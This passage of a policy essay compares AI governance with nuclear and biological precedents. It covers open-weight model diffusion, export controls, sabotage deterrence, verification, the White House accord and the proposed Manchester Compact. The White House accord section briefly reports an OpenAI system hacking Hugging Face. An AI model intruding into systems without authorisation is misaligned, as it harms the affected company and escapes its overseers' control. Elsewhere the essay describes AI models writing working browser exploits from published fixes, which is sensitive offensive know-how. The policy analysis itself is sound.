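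The cost of running AI models at a given level of performance falls at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) presents a large dataset of what it costs to run models on standard tests. It also lists earlier estimates, including yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, and Epoch AI's range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. Forecasts of when a particular dangerous capability will become cheap are therefore very uncertain, even if the general trend is clear.

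UK AISI's tests indicate roughly what an attacker might pay. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far as the other two. But on shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. Open models are not always cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with a small, cheap OpenAI model on seven tests, and DeepSeek V4 cost 41% more on the test least favourable to it.

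Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, since small models tend to do better on tests than in actual use.

The best open-weight models are much too large for a home graphics card. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill about 44 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The home models in Epoch AI's table have at most about 33 billion weights. For now, anyone who wants to run the strongest open model has to rent servers or own expensive ones. Rental companies can keep records of their customers, but nobody has such records for models run on home computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware make it impossible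 to detect misuse or enforce safeguards, and that an approach based on nuclear verification is therefore no longer enough.

### Attempts to slow the spread

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. UK AISI says this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed.

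Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos and described this as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. After a flaw is disclosed, somebody still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. The restriction also applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 the same month, with safeguards against misuse.

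The American government has not tried to stop the publication of weights. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House has a voluntary system for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but that it does not appear to cover open ones. This gap is odd because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. But even a review that covered open models would have little power over the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

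China could do more to slow the spread of open models, because its companies publish most of the best ones. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

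The exemption for published technology is sensible, because officials cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. How they would treat new releases matters more. The rule will change little if officials approve nearly every application to release an open-source model, but foreigners could lose their main source of strong open weights if the most capable models are refused. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a foreign company could still query a restricted Chinese model and try to distil it.

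### Delay as time to prepare

These measures delay the spread of AI capabilities but don't stop it. Some researchers therefore think that governments should concentrate on preparing for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses. It calls for more work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

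In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Controls on large clusters of chips can work for the frontier, because the best models keep needing more compute. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and the cost of such a model falls every year.

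Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium, at lower enrichment, each year. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. In the real world, a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related point that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because they could target a physical bottleneck.

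Toner's alternative is to treat the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, and building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software. For biology, the suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner also supports better forecasts of which capabilities are coming and limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time.

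The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. For hacking it is now about half a year, which is less time than it takes to build a vaccine factory or replace a hospital's computers. Updating policy can also take too long. Toner cites the Biden administration's DNA screening rules as an example of what to expand, but agencies had still not produced a revision 16 months after President Trump ordered one, a delay longer than any of the measured lags.

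Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, replies that defenders can use the same models. His company used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend its systems during a breach. Both can be right, because most hospitals lack the staff that a technology company has to put a new model to work immediately.

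Publishing repairs can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the fixes and wrote working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have required only one click from a victim. Defenders who use a buffer to repair thousands of flaws therefore also have to deliver the repairs before attackers can use the published fixes against them.

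Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a less capable one. They conclude that governments should watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them early. This is a good reason to try harder to delay the spread of dangerous biological models than of general ones, though governments would still need other measures after a delay of a year or two.

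Toner accepts much of this. Toner does not expect preparation to be enough if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, but still thinks it is a better use of effort than trying to deny access indefinitely. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long adapted to criminals and enemies using new tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

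## Which precedent AI resembles, and the rules each would bring

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually want inspectors and controls on chips. Those who compare it with biology tend to favour reviews of risky projects, checks on customers and better defences. Others think both comparisons mislead, or would use different comparisons for different kinds of AI. These groups disagree partly about facts, such as how long advanced chips will stay scarce, and partly about which hazard matters most.

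### An agency, chip controls and the threat of sabotage

Sam Altman has proposed something like the IAEA for AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay that rejects the idea. In the proposals that Hatz reviewed, an "IAEA for AI" might set safety standards, do technical research, promote safe uses or carry out safeguards. These jobs need very different powers. An agency could publish standards with a small staff, but to carry out safeguards it would need the right to enter data centres and something to measure there.

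The agency would also have to give governments a reason to join. Vermeer suggests assuring them that they can share in AI's benefits without building their own research infrastructure, which might add to the danger. O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, contains a similar bargain. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. Critics reply that a club of technologically advanced states could widen the gap between its members and everyone else, a complaint people also make about the nuclear system.

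*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies more on export licences and threats than on an agency. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They treat rival great powers separately from "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states.

One proposal for keeping AI from rogue actors is that governments handle advanced chips much as they handle enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. The disposal of old chips would also be checked, so that owners could not declare working ones broken and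 sell them. Most of these measures have counterparts in nuclear safeguards, but one exception is software that would shut a chip down if it crossed a border without permission.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their model weights from theft and block malicious requests. They compare blocking these requests to screening DNA orders, so their plan draws on biology as well.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence, for great powers. If a state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would disable the project. They would first tamper with the training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power over a network, and use missiles as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to try to build such an AI, and would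 have a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that its data centres were only serving ordinary customers.

The threat depends on data centres being easy to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can now defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. They may be right, but the owner of a finished model could copy its files to another site before an attack. Rivals would therefore have to act during training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do. A government might wait too long for good evidence, or act early and start a war by bombing a harmless data centre.

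The attacks on Iran in 2025 are a discouraging example, because they ended the kind of inspections this plan would need. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone approves. They therefore recommend that governments agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors in. These are sensible ways to limit the damage from sabotage, but it is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

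The plan also uses chip controls for two purposes that conflict. The United States and China both have an interest in keeping chips from terrorists, so they could cooperate on that. But American controls are aimed mainly at China, which is unlikely to help enforce a system designed to hold it back. Boudreaux and colleagues credit the NPT to the superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

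Many critics of an IAEA for AI argue that the IAEA could grow out of a common fear of nuclear weapons, which people had seen destroy two cities, but that governments have no such shared view of AI. Critics add that software changes quickly and that the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its findings, as in North Korea.

Supporters can reply that agreement sometimes comes suddenly. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas about nuclear control that would normally have seemed extreme. The moment passed before anyone negotiated a workable plan. If an AI disaster or near miss created a similar opportunity, governments could act faster with already tested methods for counting chips and checking training runs. This is a good argument for designing an inspection system now, even if no government would accept one yet.

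### Reviews, customer checks and defences

Rules modelled on those for biology would apply to projects and customers. Before a large or risky training run, a developer would describe it to an outside board, which could refuse it or demand precautions, much as American officials now review risky experiments before funding them. Companies would check who was asking for access to a model's most dangerous abilities. Researchers would agree not to do certain things, and governments would prepare defences for the capabilities that spread anyway.

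Vermeer notes some similarities that favour this approach. In both fields, private organisations lead the work but look to national and international bodies for help with principles, and researchers are often the first to point out the risks.

Customer checks could work better for AI than for DNA, because a company that sells access to a model can close a suspicious account later, whereas a DNA company cannot recall what it has shipped. This advantage disappears with an open-weight model. The biological approach would then have to rely on defences, and defences against hacking may have only about half a year to improve.

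Professional norms are the weakest part of the model. Vermeer argues that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risks, and points out that many who signed the 2023 call for a pause ignored it. The biologists who paused some experiments in 1974 were a small group with similar concerns, and had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. An AI company could break a pause in secret and profit by using the resulting model in its own research.

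A legislature could replace these norms with law. It could regulate companies directly, without having to attach conditions to research grants as the American government does in biology. A review board would have few applicants at first, since few developers can afford to train a leading model. But as training gets cheaper, more developers would have to apply, and more of them could avoid the board by working unnoticed or moving abroad. A review system for advanced AI therefore depends partly on chips staying scarce, which the nuclear model also requires.

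### The case against both comparisons

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear comparison leads governments to expect too much control over the spread of AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The essay accepts that AI might help people make weapons, but says that this is uncertain and that other things help too. For example, having more physics PhDs makes a country better able to build a bomb, but nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

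The essay mainly argues that AI has no excludable input. It calls nuclear nonproliferation an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Chips are the closest candidate, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. In this view, export controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

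AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons matter as soon as a country has one, even a crude one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a good description of competition between states, but it fits terrorism less well. For a group planning a particular attack, the first model good enough to help could make a great difference, and a better one would add little. The essay acknowledges that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might also give its first owner a lasting advantage, but describes the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

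Evidence since June 2025 supports only part of the essay. Smugglers have moved chips on a very large scale, as it warned, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Access to an input can therefore be partly restricted for long enough to matter. The comparison with PhDs also looks weaker now that AI models can carry out most of a simulated network attack. Training one physicist takes years, while a model's owner can run thousands of copies at once.

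The essay recommends working through existing institutions that manage widely available technologies, rather than an IAEA-style body. Its examples include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. This approach suits AI products in hospitals, banks and vehicles, where specialised regulators already understand what can go wrong.

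These examples are backed by more enforcement power than the essay's emphasis on standards suggests. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A country can turn away foreign aircraft that do not meet international safety standards. Nobody can similarly turn away an open-weight model, because users download it across borders. Standards also influence companies that want to sell to the public much more than they influence criminals or secret military projects. The essay's supporters could reply that chip controls will not stop those people for long either, so governments should focus on measures with lasting effects. That reply is persuasive for most uses of AI, but it offers little protection against the rare catastrophic ones.

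David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks the comparison with biology is misleading too. Pathogens attack human bodies, which have evolved defences and which medical researchers study intensively. AI could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, the economy or politics, and few people know how well these would withstand an attack. Public health also has large budgets, established rules for reporting disease and known organisations to receive the reports. Laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because they might be the first to fall ill, while an AI engineer who skips a test usually faces no such danger.

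Manheim's point about targets is the most important for policy, because it affects how much to expect from defences. A stock of masks helps against many respiratory diseases, including new ones, but no single stockpile would protect a power grid, a bank and an election. His point about reporting became weaker when California required large developers to report serious safety incidents. His overall objection matters least when someone uses AI to make a pathogen, since the target is then the human body and existing defences apply. Manheim accepts that the comparison can still help people think, provided they remember the differences.

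### A different model for each kind of AI

Vermeer's answer is that AI is too varied for one precedent. Besides nuclear technology and genetic engineering, he considers the Internet and encryption, the software that scrambles messages and data so that outsiders cannot read them. Three of the four provide a model for some kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Model | What governments might do |
|---|---|---|
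| Serious risks, high costs, and equipment that officials can monitor | Nuclear technology | Agree on the dangers to avoid, and perhaps set up an international agency |
| Minimal risks | The Internet | Fund research that companies neglect, and leave most standards to developers |
| Serious risks and low costs | Genetic engineering | Build shared norms with companies and scientists through trusted public bodies |

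The history of encryption is a warning about the last kind. From the late 1970s, the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. This probably limited its spread around the world, but the determined users who worried officials most could still get it. American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Some products included a deliberately weak version for export, and engineers were still finding security holes caused by these versions in 2015. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, courts questioned whether the government could restrict the publication of code, and officials dropped most of the controls in the late 1990s.

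Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Attempting such control could do similar harm with AI as with encryption, since companies and defenders use open-weight models too. But the benefit could be larger, because, as Vermeer also says, the dangers people fear from AI are greater than those from encryption. Even a control that some people evade might be worthwhile if it delayed a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

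A more serious difficulty is that a model can move from one row of the table to another. Kimi K3 belonged in the first row while Moonshot was training it, because training required many chips. It moved to the third row when Moonshot published the weights. Vermeer advises watching how AI develops and adapting, but governments usually take years to create an institution, and the leading open models are only months behind the closed ones. Governments would probably need rules for both stages in place before they knew which models would need them.

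Vermeer also marks genetic engineering as not dual-use, despite fifty years of worry about engineered pathogens. A note to the table explains that this label describes policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, and that the technology and people's view of the threat have both changed since. Vermeer deliberately treats biological weapons as a separate subject. The label is a fair account of what the participants discussed, because they left weapons out, but it is a poor guide to the technology, since Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme in the same decade.

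The omission matters because Vermeer recommends the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous and cheap. Deliberate misuse is likely to be the main worry with such AI, but the Asilomar rules addressed accidents. A government that followed this advice would need to add later biological policies, such as screening DNA orders and reviewing experiments for possible misuse.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

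Any international rule also needs the consent of rival states, and some technologies make that consent harder to get. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to see more before they can rule out cheating.

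The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets do little besides launch warheads and satellites, whereas ships have many uses. Inspectors of a widely used technology can learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states are less willing to admit them.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. They found that agreements faced the fewest obstacles when a technology was easy to distinguish and had few uses, as with long-range ballistic missiles. For aircraft and naval vessels, which are widely used but easy to distinguish, states could rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections. Almost no agreements emerged in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons. They developed the ratings along with the theory,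 which is a reason for some caution about the findings, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

Applied to enrichment, biology and AI, the two features give this result:

| Technology | Can an observer tell the uses apart? | How widely do people use it? | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | With difficulty, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Few uses | Inspectors must see a lot but learn few other secrets |
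| Biology | With difficulty, because vaccines and weapons need similar organisms and equipment | Throughout medicine, farming and industry | Inspectors must see a lot and could learn valuable secrets |
| AI | With difficulty, because the same chips can train a translator or a targeting system | Throughout the economy and increasingly in armed forces | Inspectors must see a lot and could learn valuable secrets |

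Vaynman and Volpe use the nuclear case to explain why governments accepted such intensive inspections. A nuclear plant's purpose was hard to judge from outside, but inspecting it revealed little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces.

The two features also fit the American objections to the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The United States argued that visits would miss cheating and expose secrets. Yet states still agreed to ban biological weapons without inspectors. States may therefore accept a rule for a technology in the dead zone while refusing the means to verify it.

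A treaty against particular military uses of AI would be very hard to verify, because military training runs differ from civilian ones in their data and code, which companies and armies most want to hide. A limit on the size of every training run, whatever its purpose, would avoid part of this problem. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips a developer used and for how long, but they would not have to judge its intentions. The Baruch Plan relied on a similar idea when it proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear work.

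Such a limit would also stop large projects with harmless aims. Governments would still worry about what inspectors might learn, since a data centre holds commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer had broken the rule. This would reduce the risk to secrets if both sides trusted the system, but each would have good reason to suspect the other of tampering with it.

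### What a loose comparison can do

Hatz defends loose comparisons by pointing to how scholars use them. Few of the 43 works in the review try to copy a nuclear institution exactly, and many borrow vocabulary instead. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" takes its logic from nuclear deterrence, and readers who know nuclear deterrence can say precisely where the AI version differs, for example in how hard it is to recognise an attack.

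Other works use the nuclear record as a warning. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead, a lesson that is useful whether or not chips resemble uranium. History can also widen the range of options. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. Someone who proposes an international monopoly over AI chips today can at least show that serious people have considered something equally ambitious.

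This is a convincing defence of the comparison as a research tool, but the review's method limits what it can prove. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain to make recommendations about AI, and their authors would tend to find the comparison useful. The review also cannot show whether policymakers who hear the comparison make better decisions, and they may remember it but forget how AI differs from nuclear technology.

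The nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons believes that this is happening, and lists examples from American policy in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People can therefore use nuclear history to make a race look as respectable as international control.

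Gibbons finds the comparison more helpful on who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve several people in launch decisions. An equivalent rule for AI might require an outside body to approve the release of the most capable models.

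The analogy is less accurate about what happens after the decision, because a nuclear weapon kills at once, while a released AI model does harm later, when other people use it for their own purposes. Gibbons cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In this respect, the decision to release an AI model matters more, especially if the company publishes the weights. Company heads also decide less independently than a president with launch codes, since they answer to boards, investors and courts, although all of these may act too late.

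### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined. Duball traces the latest demands for safety measures to an OpenAI system's hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

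The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems without authorisation. Each company would work with an independent auditor and set up a board committee to consider the audit reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump also said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

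The accord is closer to the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA than to nuclear safeguards. In both cases, the institution doing the work has a committee to oversee it, and people with an interest in the work make many of the risk judgements. But biologists who broke the 1976 rules could lose their NIH grants, while Duball found that the government had announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". All the signatories are now in much the same position as the private companies that the 1976 rules did not cover.

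The outside audits are the part of the accord most like nuclear inspection. Their value will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. An IAEA inspector works for an agency that can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the accord's audit reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board. An honest committee could still make good use of them, especially if managers had been hiding problems from it.

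Trump suggested another form of enforcement, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a commercial reason to expose one another's failures, but they cannot see inside one another's data centres, and they share an interest in avoiding stricter rules. Researchers who knew about the work on gene-edited babies did not stop it, even though they had less to lose by speaking out than AI companies do.

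The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Critics quoted by Rugaber and colleagues doubted that self-policing would be enough, and one called for legal liability and regulation. However, the accord itself says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. The recombinant DNA rules also began with a voluntary pause, but NIH replaced it with enforceable conditions about two years later. Trump has said he will not restrict the development of AI, which makes a similar progression less likely under his administration.

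The accord does not cover foreign developers. The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but the agreement does not limit what either country builds. Trump said he had not wanted to go further because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" The early nuclear talks met the same obstacle, since a country has little reason to agree to stop when it expects to win.

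### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to negotiate something wider. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

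- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The Compact would address loss of control more directly than either precedent, because uranium and viruses cannot resist instructions. Its other aims are closer to the precedents. Its incident reporting resembles the accident reports that NIH now wants biology laboratories to publish, and its independent checks resemble nuclear safeguards. Its aim of reserving AI for good purposes resembles the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention and has the same weakness, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons.

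The Compact and the accord both lack several features that made the older systems work:

| Feature | Precedent | White House accord | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count or a fixed threshold | Fissile material | None announced | None announced |
| Checks by outsiders | IAEA inspections | Auditors who work with each company | Independent experts, with powers still to be settled |
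| Oversight inside the institution | Biosafety committees | Committees of company boards | Not among the four aims |
| Reports of accidents | Biosafety rules | None announced | Prompt reports by developers |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Loss of research funding | None announced | None announced |
| Benefit for countries that join | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Does not apply | Help from Britain's AI Security Institute |

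The independent experts would have no measurement comparable to weighing a container of plutonium to confirm that people could control an advanced AI system. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a compute threshold, which the experts could at least use to identify which developers to visit.

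Members get a modest benefit. Few governments can test an advanced model themselves, and Burnham has offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries. The NPT offered much more, since a member could get help with a whole nuclear power programme. Britain has less to offer because American and Chinese companies own most of the leading models.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. One advantage is that British developers would not face rules that their foreign competitors escape. But Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not yet require by law. In biology, by contrast, the American scientists who called for an international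 meeting in 1974 had already agreed to pause their own experiments.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 is a more promising forum than a meeting of allies because both countries are members, although Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is not. The United States has so far preferred voluntary promises. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so efforts to keep AI from bad actors would achieve little without China's agreement. A Compact that both countries signed might have to be vague, as many G20 statements are, but it could still commit them to reporting serious incidents. This would give other governments some warning without requiring either country to admit inspectors or give up chips.
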